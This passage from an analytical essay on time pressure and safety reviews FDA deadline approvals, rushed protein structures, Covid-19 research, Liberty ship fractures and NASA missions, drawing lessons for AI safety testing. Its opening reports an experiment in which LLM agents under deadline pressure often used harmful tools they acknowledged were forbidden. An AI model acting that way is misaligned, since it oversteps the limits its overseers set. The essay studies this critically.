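| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 81.8% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 46.4% |

When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tools, the models answered "no" more than 99% of the time, so ignorance of the rules does not explain these results. Good behaviour before the pressure began was also a poor predictor of behaviour under pressure. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 started out almost equal and ended more than 60 percentage points apart.

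It is less clear that the deadlines caused the change. As the messages piled up, the agent also failed repeatedly with the safe tool and had many more turns in which to try the harmful one, up to 156 compared with 12 before the first message. All six kinds of pressure gave average rates between 43% and 49%, as one would expect if much of the effect came from the repeated failures and reminders they shared. However, many models turned to the harmful tool immediately after a message, and some models' outputs cited the pressure as the reason. An experimenter could separate these causes by sending some agents neutral reminders after the same number of failures and letting the safe tool work for others.

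The agents had the same number of turns whatever the message said about the deadline, so the test measured how they responded to being told to hurry, not to having less time. Human engineers face both. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

### From short tasks to dangerous work

The tile game lasted 20 minutes and paid at most $10 on top of a $5 fee. Its players also knew exactly what evidence they needed and how to get it. Someone trying to find out whether a new kind of AI system is safe may not know which test would answer the question. The auditing experiment and the telecom company's faulty algorithms suggest that time pressure does more harm when the work is harder, which would be bad for research. The database experiment doesn't fit this pattern, since its clearest loss was on the simple queries.

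It is also unclear how far results from students apply to experts. In one accounting study, professionals did better under time pressure and students did worse. But in an experiment on software maintenance, time pressure improved performance by 16% among people with little relevant knowledge and by 6% among those with more.

Experiments of this size are particularly bad at detecting rare accidents. Suppose that hurrying doubles the chance of an accident from one in 1,000 tasks to two in 1,000. If 130 people did one task at their own pace and another 130 did it in a hurry, the chance of seeing no accident in either group would be about two in three.

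## Drug approvals made just before a deadline

Some side effects are so rare that they become apparent only after many thousands of people have taken a drug. Regulators record when they approved each drug and what later went wrong with it, so researchers can search those records for rare harms that small experiments miss.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to have no time limit for reviewing a new drug, and critics complained that it was too slow. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 as a bargain. Drug companies would pay fees to fund more FDA staff, and in return the FDA would meet review deadlines. The deadline was six months for "priority" drugs, which fill a gap in treatment or significantly improve on existing drugs, and 12 months for the rest, reduced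 to 10 after 1997.

The FDA had to finish 90% of its reviews on time, and it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it fell short. Finishing a review that was already late did not help meet the target, so reviewers had a strong reason to hurry just before a deadline and much less reason just after it. This creates a natural experiment, in which researchers can compare drugs approved in the last weeks before a deadline with drugs approved earlier or later. The comparison provides weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because the drugs still under review in those last weeks may have been unusual to begin with.

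### The first study and its corrections

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that the FDA was 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug in the last two months before its deadline as at other times. Of the 97 drugs it approved in those two months, 14 (14%) later left the market for safety reasons or received a black-box warning, the most serious warning on a US drug label. Of 216 other drugs, 7 (3%) did.

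FDA approval just before the deadline predicted safety problems, while the length of the review did not. The problems apparently came from having to finish by a particular date rather than from working fast. If so, a later deadline might only postpone the rush.

That finding also weakens an obvious objection, which is that difficult drugs take longer to review and so pile up near the deadline. If difficulty explained the extra problems, the drugs with the longest reviews should have had the most. (They may have been difficult too, of course, and the extra months may have made them safer.)

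*Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, which covers medicines for rare diseases, cites other studies in which drugs with accelerated approval or a shorter time to approval had more safety problems. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* explains that accelerated approval lets companies rely on indirect signs of benefit, called surrogate markers. Any added risk for these drugs could therefore come from thinner evidence rather than hurried review.

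The FDA objected that the 2008 study contained errors, and Carpenter accepted some of the corrections. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the revised analysis, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had serious problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. Carpenter admitted missing "four or five" black-box warnings but said that the FDA's own records also omitted many.

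The gap had shrunk from more than fourfold to threefold. The percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so the argument concerned only about two dozen drugs, and a few mistakes could change the result.

### The larger study and the FDA's reply

In 2012 Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to test whether deadlines changed the timing of decisions. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, its chances had fallen to about a twelfth of that peak. There was no such peak in the sixth month before the law. For standard drugs, approvals jumped in month 12 under the first deadline and in month 10 under the second. The jump moved with the deadline, which is strong evidence that the deadline caused it.

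The evidence on safety is less firm. For 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, Carpenter and colleagues compared the odds of later trouble, meaning the number of drugs with a problem divided by the number without one. They allowed for the disease, the company's experience, the year and whether the drug had priority. Their estimates and standard errors give these results:

| Later event | Odds near the deadline, relative to other times | 95% confidence interval |
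|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times | 1.5 to 32 |
| New black-box warning | 3.3 times | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| End of sales of a dosage form, for any reason | 1.5 times | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The interval for withdrawals is so wide that the true effect could be modest or enormous.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the harm arises at the end of a review, when the FDA consults outside advisers and finalizes the label, which tells doctors about doses and risks. This would explain why the total length of a review did not matter. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff worried that deadlines were reducing the time for consulting advisers and writing the label. The label depends on what the reviewers have found, so any earlier delay leaves less time to write it. A later black-box warning might then correct a rushed label on a drug that deserved approval anyway. The evidence about advisers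 is weaker. Drugs approved near the deadline were less likely to go before an advisory committee, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two analyses.

FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli wrote in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 study contained "several clear errors" and left out obvious alternative explanations. When they cleaned the data and controlled for those explanations, the link between time pressure and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

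Their result means that the sevenfold figure is not settled, but it does not show that deadlines are harmless. With so few withdrawals and warnings, a real effect could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The FDA's economists had an interest in defending their agency, and Carpenter had one in defending the original finding, so a larger set of outcomes would be more useful than another round of corrections.

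### December, month-ends and holidays

In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) measured safety by counting reports of side effects rather than drug withdrawals. They also looked at dates that carry no official penalty. Their records covered 3,312 US applications and 4,871 approvals in Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, mostly from 1980 onwards.

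December accounted for 15% of drug approvals in the United States and 21% elsewhere, compared with about 8% if regulators had spread their approvals evenly over the year. Approvals also surged in the last ten days of each month. They rose in the United States in the week before Thanksgiving, and in China, Japan and South Korea in the week before Lunar New Year, but neither rise occurred in other countries.

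Cohen and colleagues think this pattern arises because regulators want to clear their desks before a break. Regulators approve more drugs instead of rejecting more, perhaps because people praise agencies for approvals straight away, while side effects can take years to appear. Official review deadlines can't explain the timing, since they run from the date of each application and differ between countries. A budget deadline doesn't fit either, because the FDA's financial year ends in September.

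Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported side effects than drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. Drugs approved at the end of a month had about 24% more in the United States and 8% more in Europe. The association was stronger in years when regulators left more of their approvals until December. US drugs approved just before Thanksgiving also had more reported side effects, while European drugs approved that week did not.

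These estimates are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for US drugs approved in December runs from roughly zero to 50%. Side-effect reports record suspected side effects, and widely used drugs generate more reports, although the US results persisted when Cohen and colleagues adjusted for each drug's use. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, so regulators do not seem to have left the hardest cases for the end of the year.

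Companies might have timed risky applications to fall due in December, hoping for an easy review. To test this, Cohen and colleagues looked at US drugs whose normal review period would have ended in December and found no extra side effects. This is evidence against companies having timed their applications this way, but it also casts some doubt on the claim that rushed reviews cause harm. If drugs due in December are more likely to be decided in that month, some of the harm from the rush should appear among them. Perhaps too many were decided in other months for the harm to show, or perhaps something else about the drugs actually approved in December explains their record.

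Cohen and colleagues estimate that the December rush causes at least 1,400 deaths a year in the United States and the European Union. They multiply 77 December approvals a year by about 1,200 reported side effects for a typical drug. A 20% increase adds roughly 18,500 reports, of which 7.6% involve a death. Less cautious assumptions give 9,000 deaths. In both estimates, they assume that the rush caused the extra reports and that the drugs caused the reported deaths, so the estimates are better treated as an indication of scale than as a count.

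One remedy they suggest is a "holding tank", in which drugs approved at the end of the year would get a last check in January. This resembles the buffer periods that helped software teams, and it would delay patients' access by only a few weeks.

### Patent examiners with less time

Drug studies have trouble separating the effect of hurry from differences between drugs. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, instead compared the same US patent examiners before and after promotions. The patent office expects examiners to work faster after each promotion, so they have less time for each application.

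After these promotions, examiners scrutinised applications less closely and granted more patents, and the additional patents tended to be of lower quality. The study followed the same examiners over time, so a tendency to promote lenient examiners cannot explain the change. But promotion may also bring more independence, so the shorter time may not explain the whole change.

Patent examiners who are short of time tend to err toward approval, as in the drug studies, although a bad patent is unlikely to kill anyone. An examiner has to find and explain a reason to refuse an application, so approval is often the easier decision when time is short.

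### What patients gain from speed

A slow review can also lead to deaths, as the urgency over Covid-19 vaccines showed. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours lighter regulation, argues that overly strict standards deprive patients of helpful treatments and discourage companies from developing new ones. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm.

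Whether hurrying an approval is worthwhile depends on how many deaths the drug prevents. Suppose hurrying brings a drug to patients two months sooner but raises the chance of a serious problem from 5% to 15%, as in the corrected 2008 figures. If the drug prevents 600 deaths a year, approving it two months sooner saves 100 lives. Hurrying also adds a serious problem for one drug in ten, so it saves lives overall if a serious problem causes fewer than 1,000 deaths on average. For a drug that prevents 12 deaths a year, the limit is 20 deaths.

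This is a good reason to give priority drugs a shorter deadline. But Carpenter and colleagues found no difference between priority and standard drugs in how strongly approval near a deadline predicted later warnings or withdrawals. Patients taking standard drugs may therefore face the same added risk for a smaller gain. Cohen and colleagues similarly argue that if regulators are generally too cautious, they should relax their standards all year, not just before the holidays.

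### Reviews in one or two months

The FDA launched the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher in June 2025. Under the scheme, the agency promised to review selected drugs in one to two months instead of the usual six to ten, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Hazards Ahead for FDA's Drug Review Process* (2026).

The 1992 deadlines came with money for more reviewers, but the vouchers arrived as the FDA's drug centre was losing staff. A fifth left within a year, the Associated Press (2026) reported. The FDA normally spends up to 60 days checking that an application is complete before the review begins. Eli Lilly asked for one week for its weight-loss pill, and the FDA agreed to two. According to one person involved, reviewers thought important chemical data were missing, and a senior official told them they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. The health department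 replied that the programme put rigorous scientific review first.

Speeding up one drug's review can also slow the review of others. Janet Woodcock, a former senior FDA official, said the voucher plan "probably penalizes all other applications", according to Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan*. A study of only the voucher drugs would miss any such delay.

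However, the FDA did not always keep to the target. In January 2026 Reuters reported that the agency had postponed decisions on two drugs after its scientists raised concerns about safety and effectiveness, including a patient's death. Two outside experts found the delays reassuring. The department said reviewers could adjust the timetable. A target that reviewers can openly postpone should put less pressure on them than one tied to their agency's income, although these reviewers still had to be willing to disappoint senior officials.

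The benefits could be large. One voucher went to a combination treatment for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. In a late-stage trial, the treatment had cut the risk of death by 54% (BioSpace, *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty*). By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several at least eight months sooner than normal (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). It had awarded no new vouchers since its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May. Anonymous sources said it had shelved the scheme, but the health department said the pilot was continuing.

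Twelve drugs are too few to show whether such fast reviews are safe. Even if each had a 15% chance of a serious problem, there would be a 14% chance that none had one. The FDA's staff also chose some of the first drugs because they were quick to vet, so a good record might reflect the choice of drugs as much as the quality of the reviews.

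## Research done in a hurry: protein structures and Covid-19

Hurried research is a closer comparison for AI safety than drug review or patent examination, because AI safety researchers mostly have to discover new things, while reviewers and examiners judge other people's finished work. The best evidence comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and from medical research in the first months of Covid-19.

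### Why important work attracts haste

A scientist who publishes a discovery first gets more credit than one who publishes it second. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) models how this affects the time scientists spend on a project.

In the model, two scientists have the same idea and work in secret. Each first spends money and effort to start the project, and spending more makes success more likely. Once a project has started, the scientist chooses how long to work on it before publishing. Working longer improves the result, but each extra month adds less than the one before.

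A scientist with no rival should stop when the result is improving no faster than the discount rate, r, which is how quickly a benefit loses value by arriving later. A possible rival makes waiting more expensive, because every extra month adds to the risk of coming second. In Hill and Stein's derivation, two evenly matched scientists publish while their results are still improving at a yearly rate of

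r + g(1 − c) / (Δ × (2 − g(1 − c)))

Here g is the chance that the rival has started, c is the credit for finishing second as a share of the credit for finishing first, and Δ is the longest head start, in years, that either could have. Suppose r is 5%, second place earns half the credit, and Δ is one year. A scientist then publishes when the work is improving by about 8% a year if the chance of a rival is 10%, and when it is still improving by 34% a year if the chance is 90%.

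Neither scientist gains from hurrying, because both hurry equally and each is as likely to win as if both had taken their time. Someone who cared only about the knowledge, not who found it, would let the work continue for as long as a scientist without a rival would.

Scientists also put more into starting projects that promise more credit, so those projects are more likely to have rivals. The most important projects should therefore be the most rushed and, for their type, the worst done. In Tiokhin and Derex's tile game, people cut their research short when they were racing, but the game could not show that work on the best questions suffers most.

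### The test on protein structures

To find a protein's structure, a scientist usually grows crystals of it, fires X-rays at them, and adjusts a model until it fits the resulting pattern. Nearly all such structures go into a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each one by computer. The scores, which scientists can't inflate, cover how detailed the X-ray data are, how well the model fits data held back for checking, and how many of its bond angles are implausible. Few other fields have a measure of research quality that is separate from how interesting the research was.

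Hill and Stein estimated each protein's potential by predicting how often other papers would cite its structure, using only facts that scientists knew beforehand, such as which organism it came from. Structures at the 90th percentile of potential were about 60% more likely to be in a race between teams than those at the 10th percentile. Scientists finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner, but the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure to about the 24th percentile.

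Racing cut the time taken by only about 11%, from roughly 1.9 years to 1.7. In *How bad is publish-or-perish for the quality of science?*, Clancy stresses how modest this saving was. The measured saving may be small compared with the loss of quality because the archive records time only from the X-ray session onwards, so it misses any rushing while the scientists grew their crystals. The evidence on time is also weaker than the evidence on quality. When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, the difference in quality remained but the difference in time was no longer statistically significant.

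A rough structure may be enough to show what a protein does, but the lost quality matters to chemists outside the field, who need more detail to design a drug around it. About 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories had data that were not detailed enough to meet a proposed standard for drug design, and about 45% fell short of the standard on how well the structure fit the data.

### Haste or harder proteins?

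Hill and Stein checked whether important proteins are harder to solve. When they adjusted for the size of each protein, which strongly predicts quality, the gap shrank by only a tenth. They also looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded consortia that aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and have less reason to race. These groups published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists.

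If difficulty alone explained the lower quality of work on important proteins, both groups should have done equally badly on them. The two groups produced structures of about the same quality for low-potential proteins. As potential rose, quality fell in both groups, but considerably less in the structural-genomics consortia, which spent slightly longer on the important proteins. From this difference, Hill and Stein estimate the effect of competition at 0.4 standard deviations. They prefer this estimate to the original 0.7 and consider it conservative, since the consortia may have cared a little about being first.

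The structural-genomics groups also took over a year less per structure on average, partly because they often didn't write a paper. This fits the drug approvals, where approval near a deadline predicted safety problems but the length of the review did not. People can work quickly without much loss if they save time on something other than the checks.

Hill and Stein then ran a survey experiment. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly varied the description. Those who expected to publish in a leading journal put the chance of a rival at 72%, compared with 57% for those who expected a middling one. In a separate question, those told that a rival was very unlikely expected to take 17 months to finish, while those told that one was very likely expected to take 11.

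The second group said they would skip few checks. An index of six precautions, such as repeating key experiments and proofreading, fell by 3.4%. Scientists may be reluctant to admit skipping checks, and the index did not measure how well the checks were done. In a larger survey of 8,237 researchers across several sciences, people in every field said they would finish sooner if they had a rival. Fewer than one in ten of those contacted replied, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

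### Repairs that need a second chance

Other scientists later solved many of the rushed protein structures again. These better versions closed about 75% of the gap between the original quality and the quality Hill and Stein would have expected from the structural-genomics groups. Some of the improvement probably came from better equipment. On average, the best version appeared 4.1 years after the first.

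Repairs were expensive because a better structure usually requires new crystals and a new experiment. Hill and Stein put the cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. The lower figure covers about 19,000 repeats that fully improved on the original, at $80,000 each, and the higher figure covers all 55,000 repeats, at $160,000 each. Many of those repeats brought no improvement, so the cost of racing is probably nearer the bottom of the range.

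Researchers could recover from the hurried work because the archive's scores showed which structures were weak and they could still study the proteins. A hurried safety test may not allow this. If a company releases an AI system because a poor test missed a serious fault, a better test four years later cannot undo harm already done.

The protein results may also overstate how much competition lowers quality in other research. Hill and Stein expect it to do so where quality comes from steady effort, and less so where quality depends on unpredictable breakthroughs. Important projects attract more rivals only if researchers agree on which projects are important. Structural biologists largely agree, and in the survey, a project's importance affected expected competition more in their field than in the others.

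### Papers from the first months of Covid-19

In early 2020, doctors needed results quickly because patients were dying. *Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research* (Jung, Di Santo and colleagues, 2021) matched 539 of the Covid-19 papers published up to mid-May 2020 with papers of the same design from the same journal a year earlier. *Following the science?* (Quinn, Burton and colleagues, 2021) compared 54 Covid-19 papers with others that four leading medical journals published in the same months.

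| Measure | Covid-19 papers | Comparison papers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median days from submission to acceptance | 13 | 110 | Jung and colleagues |
| Quality of case series, out of 5 | 3.3 | 4.3 | Jung and colleagues |
| Quality of cohort studies, out of 8 | 5.8 | 7.1 | Jung and colleagues |
| Low risk of bias | 33% | 73% | Quinn and colleagues |
| Median number of participants | 96 | 815 | Quinn and colleagues |
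| Retracted or seriously corrected | 13% | 0% | Quinn and colleagues |

A case series describes a group of patients, while a cohort study follows people over time to see how an exposure or treatment affects them. Part of the gap in scores between the Covid-19 case series and the earlier ones was unavoidable. Only 57% of the Covid-19 series followed patients for long enough, compared with 97% of the earlier ones, and this item accounts for about two-fifths of the difference in average scores. Nobody in May 2020 could have followed a Covid-19 patient for a year, and adding researchers would not have shortened the wait.

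Other weaknesses were avoidable. The Covid-19 papers reported their methods less completely than the other papers did. Quinn and colleagues accept that early papers on a new disease will be more descriptive, but they see no reason for less complete reporting of methods. Among the randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance, only one of the six on Covid-19 had a low risk of bias, compared with 46 of the 60 others.

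The trials that researchers planned look better than the papers they published. *Estimating the effect of COVID-19 on trial design characteristics* (Smith, DeVito and colleagues, 2023) examined trial registrations, in which researchers state their planned design. About 82% of Covid-19 drug trials assigned patients at random, compared with 70% of drug trials in general and 83% of trials for similar conditions. Fewer Covid-19 trials concealed which treatment patients were getting (45%, against 61% of trials for similar conditions). These figures show no obvious decline in researchers' ability to design a trial, but Smith and colleagues call their findings inconclusive, and a registration shows only what researchers intended.

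Retractions are a limited measure of the quality of Covid-19 research. Furuse (2024), in *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found a lower retraction rate for Covid-19 papers than for papers on tuberculosis, hepatitis C or influenza. There were many well-known Covid-19 retractions because there were so many papers. Furuse collected the data in 2023, too early to catch every retraction. However, *Characteristics of Retracted Research Articles About COVID-19 vs Other Topics* reports that journals and authors withdrew bad Covid-19 studies sooner than others, 82% of them within six months compared with 60%. An early count should have made the Covid-19 rate look too high relative to the other topics, yet it was not unusually high. But editors retract papers for fraud or serious error, and seldom because a study was too small or poorly designed.

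### Hydroxychloroquine

Early in the pandemic, people promoted the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine as a treatment based on limited data. Jung and colleagues blame one poorly designed study, published quickly, for drawing a great deal of scientific and medical effort to the drug. By 30 June 2020, one US registry listed 230 Covid-19 trials involving it. Later studies did not confirm the benefit.

Bad research then misled people in the opposite direction. *Journal Retraction Rates and Citation Metrics* recounts how two papers in *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, apparently based on fraudulent data, led the World Health Organization to pause the hydroxychloroquine part of its large trial. The journals soon retracted both papers and the trial resumed. Slower and more sceptical reviewers might have asked to see the data, though haste did not cause the fraud.

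The 230 trials are perhaps the more instructive failure. Many may have been well designed, and testing a plausible drug was reasonable. But teams that each ran a small trial of the same drug used up scarce patients and research staff without getting a clear answer.

### The RECOVERY trial

British researchers showed in the same months that a trial could be fast and reliable. Peter Horby and Martin Landray of Oxford University led the RECOVERY trial, which enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020, nine days after they drafted the plan. RECOVERY tested drugs that hospitals mostly already had, whereas vaccine developers had to create a new product.

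The design was simple. Doctors could enrol almost any patient in hospital with Covid-19. A computer randomly assigned each patient to usual care alone or usual care plus one of several drugs. Staff filled in one short follow-up form when the patient left hospital or died, or after 28 days. The main question was whether the patient was alive at 28 days. About 175 hospitals took part, and by June they had enrolled more than 11,000 people.

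On 16 June, less than three months after the first enrolment, the researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Their full report, *Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19*, compared 2,104 patients who received the drug with 4,321 who did not:

| Patients | Died within 28 days, dexamethasone | Died within 28 days, usual care |
|---|---|---|
| All | 22.9% | 25.7% |
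| On a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| On oxygen but not a ventilator | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| On neither | 17.8% | 14.0% |

The drug prevented about one death for every eight patients on ventilators. It did not help patients who needed no oxygen and may have harmed them, although the apparent harm could be due to chance. RECOVERY also found no benefit from hydroxychloroquine. Of the patients given that drug, 27.0% died, compared with 25.0% of those who were not.

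A small trial could not have found these results. The median Covid-19 trial that Smith and colleagues examined had 100 participants. If a trial that size had split its patients evenly and had RECOVERY's overall death rates, about 13 of the 50 patients on usual care would have died, compared with 11 or 12 of the 50 on dexamethasone, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Horby and Landray saved time on paperwork and detail but kept random assignment and large numbers of patients. They gave patients no dummy pills, so doctors knew who was getting the drug. That knowledge can distort a judgement about whether a patient feels better, but it can hardly distort a count of deaths. They also learned less about minor side effects than a slower trial would have. They had to wait only 28 days for each patient's result, and hospitals could treat thousands of patients at the same time.

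RECOVERY is a famous success, and researchers had registered 6,660 Covid-19 trials by November 2020, so survivorship bias is a real danger. But the argument for RECOVERY's size does not depend on its fame, because anyone could have done the arithmetic before the trial began.

### Shared protocols and shared credit

The 230 hydroxychloroquine trials and RECOVERY took place during the same emergency, so urgency alone can't explain the difference. RECOVERY's hospitals followed one protocol, which let the researchers combine data from all the hospitals' patients. The hospitals also had little reason to race one another, because they were contributing to a single result, which the researchers published under the group's name.

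Sharing credit should help according to Hill and Stein's formula too. If second place earns as much as first, c equals 1 and the extra pressure to publish disappears. Some journals, including *eLife* and *PLOS Biology*, have moved in this direction by promising not to penalise a paper because a rival published first. In *Race to the bottom*, a policy brief for the Stanford University institute SIEPR, Hill and Stein also suggest publicly funding collaborative projects that divide credit more evenly.

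Structural biologists once had an informal custom of leaving a protein to the first scientist who announced that they had grown crystals of it. Rivals could still compete to grow the crystals, an uncertain stage where several attempts improve the odds of success, and the winner could then work carefully. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained, which is a bad sign for voluntary restraint among AI developers.

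Rival AI companies might find it easier to copy RECOVERY by running the same safety test on all their systems and publishing the results together. They would need to agree on an outcome as clear as death within 28 days, which may be harder than agreeing to share the work.

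## Production and mission records: Liberty ships and NASA's low-cost spacecraft

Research projects are hard to compare, but some American shipyards built hundreds of ships to the same design during the Second World War.

In 1941 the US Maritime Commission began ordering cargo ships in huge numbers, first for Britain and then for America's own war. Over four years, 16 yards delivered 2,580 standard Liberty ships. The yards welded the hulls instead of riveting them. Workers built large sections away from the water, and cranes lifted them onto the berth for final assembly.

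Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, traced every Liberty ship from one of the largest yards, Calship in Los Angeles. The first took 273 days and 1.73 million hours of labour. In June 1943 the yard delivered one in a record 31 days, using 406,000 hours. Other large yards made similar gains. (One in Richmond, California, finished a ship in seven days as a publicity stunt, but its next fastest took 25.)

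Calship built 306 standard cargo ships, 63 of which later fractured. In 19 of these, a crack destroyed the ship or spread far enough into the deck or hull to endanger it.

Liberty ships built with less labour were more likely to fracture. For ships begun before May 1943, Thompson estimated that the chance of at least one fracture in two and a half years of service was about zero for a ship that took 1.25 million hours of direct labour and almost a third for one that took 350,000. The estimate adjusts for the date each ship was begun, so a steady wartime trend, such as worsening steel, is unlikely to explain the link.

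However, labour hours are an imperfect measure of haste, because a bigger crane can lift bigger sections and reduce the hours a ship needs even if nobody hurries. Thompson also did not account for where each ship sailed, which matters because cold water makes some steel brittle.

### Where the speed came from

Economists had long treated the Liberty ships as a classic case of learning by doing, in which workers get faster with practice. In an earlier study, the hours per ship fell 12% to 24% with each doubling of a yard's total output.

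Thompson found that much of the gain came from capital investment. Calship's workers built roughly the first 20 ships while the yard was unfinished, often without the cranes and sheds they would have later. Thompson attributes a 45% fall in hours per ship to completing the yard. The Maritime Commission also kept paying for larger cranes, welding equipment and assembly space. By the end, this investment had cut the hours per ship by about 70%, although hiring more people had raised them by about 30%.

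The 1997 paper concluded that these causes explained all of the productivity gains, leaving none to attribute to learning. In the published version, which kept the title, Thompson (2001) made the weaker claim that estimates of how fast the shipbuilders learned depend on whether the calculation includes investment. Both versions found that some of the yards' productivity gains came from lowering quality.

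Liberty shipbuilding was therefore a crash programme as well as a rush, and the urgency helped bring in the money. On 16 January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Calship won a contract for 109 more ships. The same day, the Commission approved $2.8 million for more assembly buildings and welding equipment.

### Bad welds and brittle steel

A Liberty ship had almost 600,000 feet (about 180 km) of welded joints, and welders could earn bonuses for working fast. Some cheated by slugging, which meant laying unmelted electrodes and bits of iron in the groove between two plates and covering them with a thin weld. This was much quicker than filling the groove, but it left a weak joint that looked sound. Prosecutors in Baltimore charged nine welders with slugging, and a court sent one of them, a minor, to a reformatory for 18 months.

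The yards tested their welders, but the tests were easy to cheat on. At Calship, some unskilled welders sent skilled friends or relatives to take the test for them, and others handed in sample plates someone else had made.

In early 1942, the American Bureau of Shipping, which coordinated safety inspections, wrote to inspectors and yards that finishing serviceable ships early was "of greater national importance" than making them fully durable. The Commission meanwhile held up the fastest yards' records as examples to the others, which turned a delivery deadline into something of a race. A New York newspaper complained that the Commission was using those records as a whip.

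The engineers who investigated the fractures put more of the blame on materials and design. According to a summary by TWI, a welding research organisation, their final report covered 4,694 welded merchant ships, of which 970 had fractured. It attributed the fractures to notches in steel that was sensitive to them at the ships' operating temperatures. A notch is a sharp corner or flaw that concentrates stress, such as the square corner of a cargo hatch. A crack in a riveted hull often stops at a seam, but in a welded hull it can keep going, so steel that had been adequate for riveted ships was not adequate for welded ones.

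Investigators found that faulty workmanship caused 25% of 2,504 fractures, according to UNC Charlotte's account of the repairs. The Ship Structure Committee, which continued the research, later said that further accidents gave no reason to change the investigators' conclusions.

These explanations are compatible, because a bad weld is a notch. Calship's ships had much the same hatches, so hatch design cannot explain why the ships that took fewer hours to build cracked more often. But better steel would have tolerated many of the bad welds. Haste probably used up a safety margin that was already small.

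Still, Thompson's figures suggest a stronger link with fast work than the 25% does. Part of the difference may come from automatic welding machines, which yards used more from late 1942. The machines saved labour but weakened some critical joints, even when nobody was rushing.

### Was the haste worth it?

Relatively few people died. According to the investigators' count quoted in Docs Populi's *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality*, 25 of the 4,694 ships suffered a complete fracture of the deck or bottom, eight of those sank at sea, and 26 people died.

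The lost time was modest too. Thompson assumed that a serious fracture took a ship out of service for two months and a lesser one for one month. With Calship's mix of serious and lesser fractures and a one-in-three risk of fracture, the average ship would have lost about 13 days. In wartime, getting a ship months sooner would more than make up for that loss.

But cranes and a finished yard saved most of those months. Nobody has measured how much time the bad welding alone saved, and it may not have been much. The yards might have kept most of their speed even if they had paid welders for sound joints instead of fast ones.

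### A repair within months

On 16 January 1943, the day-old tanker *Schenectady* split in two in calm water at its dock in Portland, Oregon. People heard the crack a mile away. At least ten ships had already suffered serious fractures, but this one broke in full view of a city of half a million.

The Maritime Commission set up a board of investigation, which immediately funded more than 30 research projects at laboratories and universities. This work led to many design changes between February and April, and by May the Commission had required every yard to adopt them. Engineers rounded the hatch corners and added barriers to stop cracks from spreading. According to UNC Charlotte, no ship with a gunwale bar, one type of barrier, ever failed in service.

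For a ship that took 350,000 hours to build, Thompson's estimated risk of fracture fell from about a third if it was begun before May 1943 to about a tenth if it was begun later. The yards were building safer ships and still building them quickly. Better supervision may also have contributed to the drop, since a senior official had toured the yards in spring 1943 and documented the bad welding.

The engineers made these changes before they understood the problem. It took about three months to find a way to stop a crack, but about three years to explain the cracks. The board's interim reports used the phrase "locked in stresses", which the historian Frederic Lane regarded as a figure of speech for something unknown. The board published its final report in 1946.

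This is a good result for hurried safety research, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The engineers had many cracked ships to examine, they could see whether a barrier stopped a crack, and the fleet could keep operating despite some losses in the meantime.

### NASA's "faster, better, cheaper" missions

In 1992 NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, introduced a policy called "faster, better, cheaper". The agency would fly many small spacecraft on tight budgets and schedules, and put less of its money into a few large ones.

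The policy's success rate depends on which missions are counted. Ward's *Faster, Better, Cheaper Revisited* (2010) uses a list of 16 missions from a book by Howard McCurdy. Nine of the first ten succeeded, including Mars Pathfinder, which delivered the first rover to another planet for a fifteenth of the cost of the Viking missions of the 1970s. Then four of the five missions in 1999 failed, leaving a final count of ten successes out of 16, or 63%. Government Executive's *Faster and Cheaper, but Not Better* (2000) reported that Goldin gave the Senate a more flattering figure. He said NASA had launched 146 payloads since 1992 and all but ten had succeeded, a rate of 93%. That rate is weaker evidence of how well the policy worked, because it covers everything the agency launched.

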